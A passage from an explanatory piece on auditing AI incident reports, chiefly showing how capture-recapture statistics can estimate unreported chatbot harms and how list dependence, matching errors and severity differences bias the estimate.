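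People who complain about Equifax are unlikely to be so much less truthful than people who complain about Experian, especially since many complain about both. The bureaus more likely keep different records or count different things as a dispute. An auditor who had seen only TransUnion's records might have concluded that most complainants were wrong. AI providers will also differ in what they log and how long they keep it, so auditors should compare several providers before they conclude from a missing conversation that a report is false.

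Auditors would also have difficulty getting access, because companies fear lawsuits. McGregor proposes that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer but might leave auditors with little to inspect. A voluntary audit would probably attract the companies with the best records and the least to hide.

### Estimating the harms that nobody reported

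Comparing two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of a second catch is marked, the first catch probably held about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

Suppose the public mechanism has reports of 400 separate harms from a chatbot's medical advice in one year, and the provider's own complaint file has 300. Staff compare the two lists and find 60 harms on both. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the overlap, the estimated total *N* is:

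N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The mechanism has 60 of the provider's 300 cases, or 20%. If it has also received reports of 20% of all harms, its 400 cases imply a total of 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different harms (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 are on neither. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be from about 1,600 to 2,400.

The formula works only if the lists are independent, which means that a harm on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. Let *k* be the actual overlap divided by the overlap that independent lists would have. Then:

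estimate = true total / k

If the provider tells everyone who complains to file with the public mechanism too, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. If people who have complained once feel they have done enough, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Matching errors also matter, because a harm that staff fail to recognise on both lists reduces the overlap. In each row of this table, the true total is 2,000:

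| Situation | Overlap found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, perfect matching | 60 | 2,000 |
| The provider sends complainants to the mechanism | 120 | 1,000 |
| People who file one report rarely file another | 30 | 4,000 |
| Staff miss a third of the matches | 40 | 3,000 |

Fraud data have this kind of dependence because Australian police refer victims to the charity IDCARE. Comparing IDCARE's cases with police reports would therefore tend to show too much overlap and underestimate the number of victims.

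The lists can also depend on each other when nobody sends people from one to the other, because some harms are more likely to end up on both. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 harms are severe and 1,500 are mild. The mechanism receives half of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, for a total of 400. The provider hears about 36% of the severe cases and 8% of the mild ones, for a total of 300. Even if the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is now 90 severe cases and 12 mild ones:

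400 × 300 / 102 ≈ 1,176

The estimate is about 41% too low. Separate calculations for the two groups fix this:

- severe: 250 × 180 / 90 = 500
- mild: 150 × 120 / 12 = 1,500

Analysts can easily separate out severity because the form includes a question about it. Other differences, such as how much people trust the authorities, are harder to record and could bias the estimate in the same way. A third list, perhaps from hospitals, would let analysts test for some, but not all, of this dependence.

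Adding more lists doesn't help count people who have no chance of appearing on any of them. If Lena, the invented applicant who was wrongly denied disability support by software, never learns that software made the decision, she won't report an AI incident to anyone. The formula would give the same total whether there were ten people like her or ten thousand.
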